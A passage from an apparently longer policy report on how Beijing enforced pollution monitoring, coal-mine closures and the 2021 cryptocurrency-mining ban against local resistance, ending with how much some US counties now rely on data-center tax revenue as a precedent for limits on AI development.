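The best evidence on detection comes from air pollution. Until 2012 or later, local environmental bureaus collected readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. City leaders had reason to want low figures, because both clean air and the growth that came from polluting factories counted toward their promotion. An official could leave out the readings from the worst hours or write down a smaller number.

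Beijing then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent it their readings in real time. It ordered 74 cities to connect theirs by January 1, 2013, another 116 by January 1, 2014, and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The system triggered an alert if two nearby stations gave inconsistent readings. A daily average now required at least 20 hours of data instead of 12, and an annual average required 324 days instead of 60, which made it harder to drop bad days.

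*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) used the switch to measure how much pollution cities had been hiding. It studied 654 stations in 123 cities with a regression discontinuity design, which compares outcomes just before and just after a cutoff, here the day a city's monitoring became automatic. Real pollution changes with weather, season and economic activity, but there is no reason for it to jump on that day. The study tracked PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, because the equipment that measured it stayed the same.

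When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35 percent of the average after automation. Cities had been reporting only about two thirds of the PM10 in the air. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on those dates, so the air had probably not changed. Reported PM10 also stayed higher afterwards. The published version of the study (2022) gives the same 35 percent.

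Dishonest reporting was widespread but varied by city. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump in reported pollution after monitoring was automated separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of those. The average jump across the cities was 28.2 micrograms, or roughly 30 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where Beijing most needed accurate data. The researchers did not test whether these cities relied more on polluting industries for revenue or jobs.

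A city could have hidden some of its past cheating by switching just before a seasonal fall in pollution. Half of the cities in the first wave switched before their deadline, so Greenstone and colleagues also looked separately at the cities that switched on the deadline, since they had not chosen the date.

Tampering continued after monitoring was automated. In 2018 a court in Shanxi convicted 16 people, including the former head of the environmental bureau in Linfen, a coal city, of interfering with national air monitors. They had blocked the intakes and sprayed water around the stations. This was harder than having one person falsify a figure in an office, because it required repeated visits to equipment that Beijing was watching.

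The monitors' effect on enforcement is less certain. Greenstone and colleagues measured whether cities reported pollution honestly, which is a condition for punishing them over it, but not whether cities then acted against factories. Satellite data show the air getting cleaner throughout 2011 to 2016, both before and after most cities automated their monitoring. Fixed stations can measure the air that drifts past them, but they can't show whether a coal mine 40 kilometers away is still operating at night.

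### Central inspection teams

Real-time data can show Beijing that a city is polluted, but someone still has to inspect the factories. From 2016 the central government sent inspection teams that reported directly to it instead of to the provinces. They took complaints from residents and visited polluters, and their first round covered all 31 provinces. More than 17,000 officials were disciplined as a result.

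Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO(2) pollution to China's environmental inspections*, compared cities and coal power plants that inspectors reached at different times in 2016 and 2017. In an earlier version of the study, they found that sulfur dioxide at the plants fell by 25 to 27 percent while the inspectors were there, but returned to its previous level about two months after they left. Plants had cut emissions partly with short-term measures that also reduced their electricity output, which no plant would want to keep up for long.

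The decision rule predicts this. In the earlier invented numbers, the local loss L from closing the mines all year is 30, the penalty F is 50 and there is no compensation. Suppose the chance of being caught is 0.9 during a one-month inspection and 0.1 over the other eleven months together. Closing for the inspection month costs the county 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, far less than the expected penalty of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so it closes the mines. Closing for the other eleven months would cost 27.5, more than the expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so it reopens them. The county's expected loss for the year is 7.5, compared with 30 under full compliance.

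After central inspectors left, pollution rebounded fastest at plants that answered to the central government and more slowly at those that answered to local governments, which doesn't fit the usual account of local protection. A large company owned by Beijing may outrank the city bureau that is supposed to regulate it, so no local authority can discipline it once the inspectors have gone. Mergers can create the same problem by replacing small mines that a county could close with large state companies that it can't.

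Repeat inspections two years later had a smaller effect, apparently because plants had learned how serious the campaign was. Sustained pressure needs permanent staff whose loyalties lie outside the county, and a further reform tried to provide them. It made county environmental bureaus branches of the prefecture's bureau, one level up, which took over their funding, tasks and choice of personnel. Air quality seems to have improved where provinces adopted this reform, most likely because inspectors became less dependent on county leaders and the firms close to them. Extra money is a less likely explanation, since the reform did little to increase the bureaus' funding.

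### The coal capacity cuts of 2016

By 2015 China again had more coal than it could sell. Prices had fallen since 2012, and press reports said more than 90 percent of coal companies were losing money. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Winners and Losers* that local governments made the surplus worse by supporting uncompetitive mines for the sake of growth, jobs and revenue.

On February 1, 2016, the State Council ordered the elimination of 500 million tons of annual coal capacity within three to five years, and the restructuring of another 500 million. Together these equaled about a quarter of China's typical annual coal output. The order also stopped approvals of new mines for three years, except those that replaced old capacity. Mines had to close if they were below a regional minimum size, which ranged from 90,000 tons a year in much of the south to 600,000 in Shanxi and Inner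 Mongolia.

By official count, mines with a combined capacity of about 810 million tons closed in three years, about 290 million in 2016, 250 million in 2017 and 270 million in 2018. Average annual output fell by only about 340 million tons, from 3.88 billion in 2012–2015 to 3.54 billion in 2016–2018. The gap does not prove fraud, because many of the closed mines had been idle or working below capacity, and the cuts had only begun in 2016. But reported capacity is a poor measure of how much mining stopped, as the number of closed mines was in 1999.

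Some local governments went further than the national rules required. In Guizhou, those rules required mines below 90,000 tons to close, but the provincial government decided that companies with less than 300,000 tons of capacity had to close. Liupanshui, a coal city in Guizhou, enforced the order and closed 55 mines between 2016 and 2020, even though it is one of the most coal-dependent places in this history. Coal mining and processing still made up 55.2 percent of the city's output in 2022.

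Liupanshui gave up a modest amount of capacity, however. The 55 mines had a combined capacity of 13 million tons, or about 240,000 tons each, and the city's plan for 2025 still allowed up to 120 mines. Shanxi planned to cut 110 million tons by 2020, equal to 11 percent of what it mined in 2015. A government that depends on coal can carry out an order like this without threatening its budget if it can choose to close small mines and keep the big ones.

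The cuts also made the remaining mines more valuable. Coal prices rose sharply after 2016. Ge and colleagues compared listed coal companies with listed firms in industries that had little connection to coal. They estimate that the policy raised the coal companies' revenue by 28.8 percent and reduced their debts by 26.7 percent, after allowing for the decline already under way. Their estimate for profits, an increase of more than 82,000 percent, means little because the companies had been earning close to nothing. Listed companies are the largest and strongest in the industry, so these results are weak evidence of how the owners of small mines fared.

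A national cut therefore gave local governments reasons both to cooperate and to cheat. If every province closes some mines, the price of coal rises and the surviving large mines pay more tax. A province gains even more if the others close their mines while it quietly keeps mining. Zipp spent 12 months in Shanxi and Henan and interviewed 148 officials, workers, managers and others. He found that officials carried out the cuts enthusiastically from 2016 to 2018. After that, coal output rose again, more in Shanxi than in Henan. He describes officials between the center and the counties who chose which policies to implement by using one demand from above as a reason not to meet another. Some justified not acting on environmental orders by pointing to workers' protests that were already under way.

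### Who received the money

In May 2016 Beijing set up a fund of 100 billion yuan to resettle workers, perhaps because earlier closures without compensation had made enemies. The fund covered both coal and steel, where the government was also cutting capacity, though it is often described as money for coal. Coal executives complained that an equal split would give each worker only about 55,000 yuan. That implies about 1.8 million workers, which matches the labor minister's estimate early that year of 1.3 million job losses in coal and 500,000 in steel.

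Under state policy, a company closing a mine could move workers to other jobs, let those within five years of retirement stop work on a living allowance, end contracts with severance pay, or help people find work elsewhere. The fund was meant mainly for employees of state-owned companies, although workers at eligible private mines could also benefit.

This left a large gap, because about 77 percent of the mines that closed or cut capacity were not state-owned, according to Ge and colleagues. In *Political economy of just transition*, Wang and Lo (2022) found that workers from private mines in a city in Inner Mongolia received almost no meaningful help with resettlement.

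*Hidden Dimensions of Injustice in the Green Transition* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) reports what mines received for closing, according to an energy official in Guizhou. The last column is calculated by division.

| Owner | Annual capacity closed (tons) | Payment (million yuan) | Yuan per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 150,000 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Private | 300,000 | 4.6 | 15 |
| State | 150,000 | 12 | 80 |
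| State | 420,000 | 30 | 71 |

State mines received more than four times as much per ton as private ones, plus payments for their workers that private mines did not get. The official explained that employees of state companies had a legal right to compensation and that private mines customarily paid none. Even the private rate was higher than the 10 yuan per ton that Jiangsu had offered almost two decades before, in the earlier campaign.

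Little of this money replaced what local governments lost. Officials in a coal town told New Security Beat (2024) that national transition funds subsidized only community infrastructure, restoring mining sites and welfare. In the decision rule, T is compensation to the government that has to enforce the order. Most of the 2016 money instead went to companies and their workers, which might reduce protests but does not help a county pay its salaries.

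Local governments could sometimes make money from a closure in other ways. The state-owned Bh Mine in Liupanshui had leased farmland from nearby villages for 25 years. When it closed in 2013, villagers expected to get their fields back, but the district government took the land and auctioned the right to use it.

### What happened to workers

Zhang and Zhang were part of a team that visited seven mines around Liupanshui in the summer of 2021 and interviewed 60 people, including miners, managers, villagers and officials. The clearest case is M Mine, owned by one of the largest state coal companies in Guizhou. In late May 2016 the city turned Beijing's order into targets and gave companies three months to meet them. The company announced on August 10 that it would close the mine, and workers sealed the entrances on September 12.

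M Mine was still profitable, coal prices were rising, and the company had recently invested 70 million yuan to raise productivity. Its former party secretary said the closure was a political duty with no room for bargaining. He would have liked more time to work out which option would cost the company and its workers least.

Workers said they were "the first to be laid off and the last to be notified". One miner learned at the end of a shift that the entrance would be sealed that night, and his team left its tools in the tunnel. The province's rules entitled workers to choose between early retirement and a cash settlement, but the company decided to transfer everyone to its other mines, saying it had no time to draw up individual plans for 1,345 people. In a vote of workers' representatives, 80 percent opposed the transfer. The company then sent a team to do "ideological" work among them,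 and in a second vote they all approved a revised plan.

The company received 480 million yuan for closing M Mine and spent 340 million of it on social insurance and redundancy payments, or about 250,000 yuan per worker. That is several times the national average that executives had complained about. A manager said this still left too little for retired workers, the families of accident victims and environmental repairs. In 2017 more than 100 former employees asked the city, without success, to base their compensation on M Mine's average annual income of 56,000 yuan instead of the company average of 30,000.

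People at smaller or earlier closures fared worse. A former worker at Bh Mine was living on his own crops and a stipend of less than 100 yuan a month, and another found out only after the closure that he had no medical insurance. Bh Mine, a state mine, later reopened briefly under a new company, which refused to count the years that people had worked there before.

These interviews show how closures happened in one city. The researchers chose the mines to cover different kinds of ownership and size, so the interviews don't show how typical the cases are. Ge and colleagues looked for the same effects across the country, using a household survey of about 35,000 adults from 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. They compared people in cities where mines closed or cut capacity with people in other cities.

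The share of people with a job hardly changed, apparently because residents of affected cities became less likely to work in mining but more likely to work in shops, wholesale trade or real estate. But annual incomes fell by 899 yuan, or 5.5 percent of the average. The share who thought the country had a serious employment problem rose by 3.7 percentage points, and the share who were divorced rose by 0.4 points, from a base of about 2 percent. The losses fell mainly on people over 35 and people without a college education.

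Ge and colleagues counted offenders per million residents using court judgments from 2014 to 2018. They found that property crime also rose, mostly crimes committed by one person that led to short sentences, while violent crime stayed about the same. The income losses and the increase in crime were concentrated in cities where private mines made up more of the closures, which fits the way the government distributed the money.

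The income estimate may include some losses that the closures did not cause. The last survey before the policy was in 2014, and coal prices kept falling until the end of 2015, so a coal city would probably have lost income between the 2014 and 2016 surveys even if Beijing had closed nothing. The survey also leaves out Inner Mongolia, one of the main coal regions. But the study counts a city as affected if it had even one closure. Almost half of the people in the sample live in such cities, which would make the effect on real mining towns look smaller than it was.

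### Which instrument did the work

Compensation can't explain the fall in deaths, since the fund began in May 2016 and Wright's comparison ends that year. It doesn't explain most of the closures after 2016 either, because most of the mines that closed or cut capacity were private and received little. At M Mine, which was compensated generously, managers describe an order they could not refuse. Compensation probably did more to limit state workers' anger than to persuade any local government to act. The lack of compensation may matter more in the long run, because a county that has lost its coal income and received nothing has a strong incentive to let a mine reopen.

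Falling coal prices made closures cheaper in 2015 and early 2016, when most mines were losing money anyway. They can't explain the improvement in safety, because deaths fell steeply in the years after 2003, when coal was scarce and prices were high. M Mine also closed while prices were rising. Prices may have had more influence on whether closures lasted. Coal prices rose after 2016, and within a few years mines in Shanxi were reopening, although the end of the campaign could explain the reopenings equally well.

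The effects of detection and penalties are harder to separate, because neither does much without the other. The automatic monitors come closest to isolating detection, and they had a large and lasting effect on what cities reported. The inspection teams combined detection with punishment and had a large effect on pollution, which lasted about two months after they left. The monitors' effect probably lasted longer because they stayed in place. Mergers also lasted, and they were the only instrument that reduced the number of places to watch. They are therefore a plausible cause of much of the safety gain, along with the better equipment and higher wages that came with growth.

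No one has been able to measure the effects of these policies separately, because Beijing introduced most of them nationwide and let them overlap. Death quotas, dismissals and mergers all applied to the same provinces during the ten years that Wright compares. Every province improved by around 60 percent or more, which suggests causes that reached all of them, but those could be national policies or national economic growth. The evidence on automation and inspections is better because they were introduced in different cities at different times.

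The studies also don't establish whether local dependence on coal revenue still mattered in 2016. Ge and colleagues listed the mines that closed or cut capacity in each city from 2016 to 2018, and by how much. Researchers could match those lists to coal's share of each city's revenue in 2015, and use satellite images to see which mines were digging again by 2020, to test whether the cities that depended most on coal revenue had closed the least.

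## The ban on cryptocurrency mining in China, 2017 to 2025

In 2021 Beijing told local governments to shut down cryptocurrency mines. The ban is the closest precedent for limits on AI development because it applied to large computing facilities, at least one of which a city government had invited in and subsidized.

### What the machines do

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency with no bank to keep its accounts. In the mining of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The owner of the first computer to find it earns new bitcoins. A miner's income therefore depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, known as the hashrate, and electricity is one of its main costs. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for this task. Until September 2022, miners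 of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used graphics processing units (GPUs), which can also train AI models.

Mining suits places with spare power because the machines can run anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. A local government could turn that power into sales, taxes and some jobs without waiting for a new power line to the coast. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026), four western provinces (Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan) had nearly 90 percent of China's Bitcoin mining before the ban. The combined share of Sichuan and Yunnan, which have large dams, rose from 30 percent in the dry winter to 63 percent in the wet summer.

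Xinjiang's Bitcoin miners relied on coal power. Tully (2021) reported in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?* that when a coal mine there flooded in April 2021, the resulting blackout halted at least a third of Bitcoin's global computing power.

### From a trading ban to a mining ban

The first restrictions, in 2017, stopped people from trading cryptocurrencies, exchanging them for yuan and selling new ones to investors. They didn't cover mining. China had about 77 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2018 and still had over half until the 2021 ban.

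In February 2021 Inner Mongolia's government published draft rules against new mining projects but let existing ones continue. On May 21 a committee of the State Council promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Four days later Inner Mongolia issued eight measures against mining. Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down on June 9, and Qinghai also issued an order in early June, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. On June 12 Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut off miners' power. On June 18, four weeks after the committee's statement, Sichuan told local electricity companies to find miners and stop supplying them at once, and barred local authorities from approving new projects.

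Beijing formally banned cryptocurrency mining nationwide on September 24, according to Orange Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. Beijing cited carbon emissions and disruption to the "economic and financial order".

The provinces acted much faster than they had on coal in 2005, probably because they had less to lose. Electricity that miners no longer bought could go to other provinces, and George and colleagues found that the mining provinces' electricity exports to the rest of China rose by 14 percent after the ban. Two large dams that began generating in June 2021 account for some of the increase, so it overstates how easily provinces replaced the miners as customers.

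Some provinces also had energy targets to meet. On June 3 the central planning agency warned nine provinces, including Xinjiang, Yunnan and Qinghai, that they were doing badly on limits to their energy use. Closing mining sites was probably one of the less painful ways to comply, since they use a lot of power and employ few people. Sichuan wasn't on the list and was the slowest of the four main mining provinces to act, but the pattern isn't perfect, because Inner Mongolia wasn't on it either and acted first.

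### What happened to electricity use

A local government can issue an order promptly without enforcing it, so George and colleagues looked for the ban's effect in electricity data. They used difference-in-differences to compare monthly consumption in the four main mining provinces with consumption in the others, from January 2018 to July 2023. The ban reduced consumption by about 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or 5 percent, in the average mining province. The total reduction across the four provinces equaled 0.59 percent of China's electricity consumption. The result held when they controlled for COVID-19 lockdowns and for the energy warnings of June 2021.

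Electricity consumption fell clearly in three of the provinces but not in Sichuan. George and colleagues offer two explanations. Sichuan's government was more lenient at first, and its many small dams may have let miners use off-grid power that regulators couldn't see. The first explanation fits better. The second works only if the miners had been off the grid all along, because recorded consumption should have fallen if they had left the grid after the ban. Growth in other demand may also have hidden a fall in mining, which is hard to rule out for a single province.

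Provinces with little mining searched for it too. In early September 2021 Zhejiang began tracing miners by their IP addresses and found some in state agencies, companies and schools, according to Forkast's *China's Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations*. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) reported similar discoveries in Jiangsu. Guangdong, Heilongjiang and Shanxi also seized mining machines, which were among the more than 3,500 described in Forkast's *China seizes over 3,500 Bitcoin mining rigs, hikes electricity rates*. That total is about 2 percent of the number one company had been running in Fuzhou.

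### The Fuzhou case

Fuzhou is a city in Jiangxi province, far from the main mining provinces, and shares its English name with the capital of Fujian. From 2015 to 2021, Xiao Yi was its Communist Party secretary, a post that can carry more power than the mayor's.

In 2017 he traveled to Germany with the businessman Lin Qingxing and signed a deal with Genesis Mining, then one of the biggest Bitcoin mining companies. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) puts the planned investment at more than $1.6 billion. The city would provide land, resources and political support, Lin's company would build and run the site, and Genesis Mining would supply the machines. The city government announced "supercomputing" data centers for half a million servers and didn't say outright that they were for mining.

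According to the court, Xiao gave mining companies fiscal, capital and electricity support from 2017 to 2021. State television described how he hid what Lin's company did. Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, reports that the company posed as a big data and cloud computing business, and that Xiao told it to "put up a performance" when other officials visited or inspected it. According to a state media account quoted by Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency site, the company ran about 160,000 machines a day and used 10 percent of Fuzhou's electricity, and Xiao told departments to fabricate statistical reports and reclassify the company's electricity use.

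The 10 percent figure seems to come only from state media, and the city had altered the underlying records, but a rough calculation suggests that it is about the right size. Suppose each of the 160,000 machines drew 1.3 kilowatts, about as much as the Antminer S9, a common Bitcoin machine of the time, and ran all year. Together they would have used

160,000 × 1.3 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1,800 GWh.

If that was a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity use, the total was about 18,000 GWh a year, or 5,000 kWh for each of the city's 3.6 million people, which is close to China's average in 2020. If Fuzhou used less per person than the average, mining's share was above 10 percent.

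Relabeling the power would have misled anyone who checked how much electricity Fuzhou's data centers or factories used, but it would not have distorted George and colleagues' results, because they measured each province's total consumption.

A business dispute seems to have exposed the scheme. In September 2018 Lin's company began keeping Genesis Mining's share of the mining income and accused it of paying its electricity bills late. The next year Genesis Mining sued in a Fuzhou court for the return of 560,000 GPUs and 60,580 Bitcoin machines. The Block's sources said the case went badly at first because the local government was protecting Lin. Genesis Mining then went to the German embassy, and the case eventually reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million GPUs. Because of the attention, senior officials learned what the "supercomputing" centers were.

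The Block suggests that the story might have ended differently if the customer had been Chinese. According to TechNode, some people in the industry think the dispute contributed to Beijing's decision to ban mining, though nothing official confirms this. The record shows that the machines ran for years while using perhaps a tenth of a city's power. The city's own officials compiled the electricity statistics, so the size of the load did not help Beijing find it.

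The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021. Its disciplinary commission said he had supported mining that did "not conform with the national industrial policy". The accusation covers years when mining was discouraged but legal. Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) reported that he pleaded guilty in December 2022. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

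### Revenue, bribes or promotion

The court convicted Xiao for helping the miners and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes between 2008 and 2021. According to Caixin's account of the court statement, he took the bribes for helping people win construction contracts and promotions. He had not yet received 57.82 million yuan of the total when investigators caught him, according to the Xinhua report relayed in Ukrainian News' *Former Chinese political advisor sentenced to life imprisonment for graft*. The bribes began nine years before the mining did, so we can't treat the whole sum as payment for protecting Lin.

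Some of the money may still have come from mining. The disciplinary commission accused Xiao of colluding with the owners of illegal private businesses for personal gain. Chinese cryptocurrency media reported rumors that Lin had paid him 8,000 bitcoins, but The Block could not verify them.

City revenue explains this case less well than it explained the coal counties. The project promised taxes, jobs and growth, and Xiao may have believed in it at the start. But Fuzhou gave the company public money and help with electricity, and the court said Xiao's actions led to heavy losses of public property. If so, the city probably lost money on the miners overall.

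The desire for promotion could by itself explain Xiao's conduct. He presented the company as a model of the digital economy, and an employee recalled days when seven or eight groups of guests came to learn from it. An official whose superiors reward investment in technology has reason to protect a showpiece company even if it loses money. The same ambition could lead city officials to subsidize AI data centers.

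Almost everything known about Xiao's conduct comes from the Party, the court and state television, which broadcast his apology months before he was sentenced. These sources had no reason to dwell on what his superiors knew about the project. His life sentence is also a poor guide to the penalty for hosting miners (F in the decision rule), because 125 million yuan in bribes could have led to a long sentence without any mining.

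### How much mining came back

Bitcoin's total hashrate can be calculated from public data, but its division among countries has to be estimated because nobody counts mining machines directly. The best-known estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the income. Pools can see their members' IP addresses, which indicate where the miners are. The data cover pools with only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and the method assumes that other miners are spread across countries in the same way. Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a server abroad. The center's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows Germany and Ireland with 3 and 2 percent of world mining, although the center knows of no meaningful activity in either.

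More recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a site run by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) says that the figures combine pool data with data on machine sales and the use of firmware, the software built into the machines. The table shows both series, with hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. The hashrates for early 2021 and January 2022 are calculated from the center's figures for the United States.

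| Date | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate (EH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | over 50% | about 75 or more | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Luxor |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Luxor |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Luxor |

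Mining in China did collapse at first. The world's total hashrate, which miners can't fake, fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, well under half its January level. George and colleagues found that the size of the drop closely matched China's estimated hashrate before the ban.

China's reported share of zero for July and August is less believable, and so is the jump to 22 percent in September. The Cambridge center doubted that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale within a month. It considered it more likely that many had kept mining all summer while connecting through foreign servers, and later felt confident enough to use Chinese ones. By January 2022 China probably had at most about half its earlier hashrate, but it was again the second-largest mining country, after the United States.

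The later decline from 21 percent to 14 percent doesn't show that the ban was slowly working, because the two series use different methods. China's share can also fall simply because mining grows faster elsewhere. Luxor's figure of 115 EH/s is more computing power than China had before the ban. Newer machines make more guesses with the same amount of electricity, so this doesn't mean that mining uses more electricity than it did. But the increase would be a poor result for a government that wanted to limit computing power as well as energy use.

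Reports of a revival in late 2025 mostly pointed to Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cited industry sources who said that brokers had been shipping large batches of machines there all year, but it could not confirm this, and Luxor's data don't break China down by region. In Sichuan, mining may never have stopped, if electricity use there never fell. Bitcoin's price reached a record of about $126,000 in October 2025, which would have encouraged miners everywhere.

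A crackdown in Xinjiang followed in December 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), written for Luxor, reported that about 400,000 machines had gone offline and that China's hashrate had fallen from 145 to 125 EH/s. The number of machines is doubtful. MEXC's *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, an Indonesian article on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, traces it to a post on X by Jack Jianping Kong. The article also reports that North American pools lost about 200 EH/s in the same days, twice as much as Chinese pools, and that most pools had nearly recovered by December 18.

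The figures are also inconsistent. Early reports put the loss at 100 EH/s, which would mean 250 trillion guesses a second for each of the 400,000 machines. Luxor's figure of a 20 EH/s fall would mean 50 trillion. Either the count was wrong or many of the machines were soon running again.

Luxor attributes a further decline in China's hashrate in 2026 to enforcement in Xinjiang, but falling prices explain it at least as well. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and the middle of 2026. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, hashrate fell by 8 percent in China and 12 percent worldwide, so mining shrank slightly less in China than in countries where it is legal. The central bank and 12 other departments renewed their campaign against cryptocurrencies in late 2025, but Caixin's *China Fortifies Its 'Firewall' Against Crypto* (2025) describes the campaign's target as speculative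 trading.

### Compared with coal

Large mining sites should be easier to close than small coal pits. Four provinces held most of them, and a site with thousands of machines has to buy a large, steady supply of electricity. Yunnan and Sichuan could therefore act through power companies without inspecting every building. In November 2021 the central planning agency focused on large sites and those with state-owned backers, and threatened punitive electricity prices.

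The coalition against closing cryptocurrency mines was also smaller than the one against closing coal mines. Lin's company had used perhaps a tenth of a city's power, but it laid off more than 1,000 people when it shut down, roughly the workforce of a single coal mine, M Mine in Liupanshui. It also leased no coal from villagers, so they had no lease income to lose.

The advantage disappears when a site is small or generates its own power. The Cambridge center says that underground miners spread their machines over many small sites and use off-grid electricity. A miner with a few dozen machines beside a small dam in Sichuan is about as hard to find as a pit that operates at night.

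Unlike coal seams, mining machines can be moved abroad. After May 2021 Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose, and George and colleagues found that much of the imported equipment went to states with established mining operations, such as Texas and Georgia. The American share of world mining grew from 10.6 percent in January 2021 to 37.8 percent a year later. Kazakhstan had 18 percent by August 2021, but power shortages later forced miners there to suspend work. The9, a Shanghai company with more than 35,000 machines in China, arranged to rent 15 megawatts of capacity in Russia, according to The Block's *US-listed bitcoin miner The9 eyes Russia relocation after China crackdown* (2021). That was enough for only a fraction of its machines.

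By the end of 2021 the world's hashrate had almost recovered. George and colleagues estimate that miners' move abroad, including the extra electricity that American mining states used, canceled about a third of what the ban saved.

Cryptocurrency miners' ability to relocate probably made the ban easier for provinces to enforce. An owner who could ship his machines to Texas had less reason to bribe an official in Xinjiang than the owner of a mineral mine, which can't be moved. A ban that worked partly because the industry could move abroad may meet more resistance if other countries adopt it too.

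GPUs add another difficulty, because their owners can repurpose them without moving them. When Ethereum stopped needing miners on September 15, 2022, the hashrates of other GPU-mined currencies jumped. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30 percent of the fall in electricity use.

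## AI data centers in local budgets, 2023 to 2026

Fuzhou seems to have lost money on the cryptocurrency miners that Xiao Yi protected, but a few American counties now get a large part of their revenue from data centers. Companies have built these much faster since 2023 to train and run AI models. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects about $1.3 billion in taxes from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). The tax figures cover all data centers, including those that store files or process bank payments, so they overstate what AI alone contributes.

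### How much counties depend on data centers

Loudoun County, in the suburbs of Washington, D.C., has more than 250 data centers. Internet companies began opening offices there in the 1990s, along a backbone of fiber-optic cable. Data centers now supply almost 40 percent of the county's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). The county has spent the money on schools and roads, and has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over the past decade.

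Some people in Loudoun give higher figures, probably because they divide by a smaller total. The Loudoun Coalition, a civic group that wants the county to rely less on data centers, puts data centers at 45 percent of local taxes in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Juli Briskman, a county supervisor, put them at about 50 percent of revenue and called that fiscally irresponsible, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun supervisors to discuss possible data center moratorium Tuesday*. If data centers pay $1.3 billion, that is 40 percent of a total of about $3.25 billion, or 50 percent of $2.6 billion. Even 50 percent is below the roughly 70 percent that coal brought in around Lüliang. But data centers account for 69 percent of the increase in Loudoun's tax revenue this fiscal year, so the county needs them even more for growth than for its existing spending.

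Data center revenue in neighboring Prince William County rose from about $52 million in fiscal 2020 to a projected $549.7 million in fiscal 2027, or 28 percent of general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local's *Prince William bills to rise $203 under flat tax rate* (2026). Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget* (2026) gives 57.23 percent of general revenue to the schools. If the county splits data center money the same way, the schools get about $315 million of it. Homeowners benefit too. The county executive proposed a real estate tax rate of 90.6 cents per $100 of value. Some supervisors objected that residents deserved more relief when data centers were paying so much, and the board adopted a rate of 86.5 cents.

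Most places are at an earlier stage. Denton, Texas, has two data centers. The larger belongs to Core Scientific, which built it to mine Bitcoin and has since converted it for AI. The value of Denton's taxable property rose 18 percent in one year, largely because of business equipment, and the city proposed to cut its tax rate by 7.9 percent while collecting more money (KERA News, *Denton starts planning out $2.22B budget*, 2026). Fulton County, Georgia, is relying on data centers that haven't opened yet. Its proposed budget assumes that taxable property will grow about 7 percent, which county staff call high and risky (Clark, *Fulton’s 2027 budget rides data center wave*, 2026).

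Data centers employ few people for the money they bring in. A company that invests $200 million in a Texas data center can qualify for the state's tax break by creating 20 jobs. Officials in Lackawanna had two reasons to protect their steelworks, jobs and tax revenue. In a data center county, tax revenue is usually a much stronger reason than jobs. Construction workers are an exception, and electricians' union members in Loudoun opposed a pause on new projects because they feared losing work.

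### Stafford County's forecast

Stafford County, south of Prince William, approved its first data center in 2023 and still earns little from the industry. In April 2026 its chief financial officer, Andrea Light, presented a revenue forecast for five approved campuses. Developers have proposed 31 buildings there, and the forecast assumes they complete 20 within ten years. Potomac Local (2026) reports that revenue before incentives would be $5.6 million in fiscal 2026 and $4.9 million in 2027, then rise to $33.3 million in 2028 and $168.4 million in 2034.

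Stafford won't keep all of this revenue, because an agreement with Amazon returns part of it as grants. The agreement runs until 2051 and covers three of the five campuses. It also holds the tax on equipment in qualifying buildings at $1.25 per $100 of value, less than a third of Loudoun's $4.15. In 2028 Stafford would keep about $24.5 million of its $33.3 million, and in 2035 it would keep $145.8 million and pay back $21.1 million. Some supervisors complained that the sites tied to Amazon offer residents "almost zero upside."

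The forecast also lets us estimate how dependent Stafford would become. The $24.5 million expected in 2028 equals 7.6 percent of the property taxes in the proposed 2027 budget, which must therefore total about $322 million. Data centers supply roughly 1.5 percent of that now. If the county's other property taxes stayed at $322 million, data centers would supply

145.8 ÷ (145.8 + 322) = 31 percent

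of the total in 2035. If the other taxes grew by 4 percent a year, the share would be about 25 percent. Within a decade, Stafford could depend on data centers about as much as Prince William does today.

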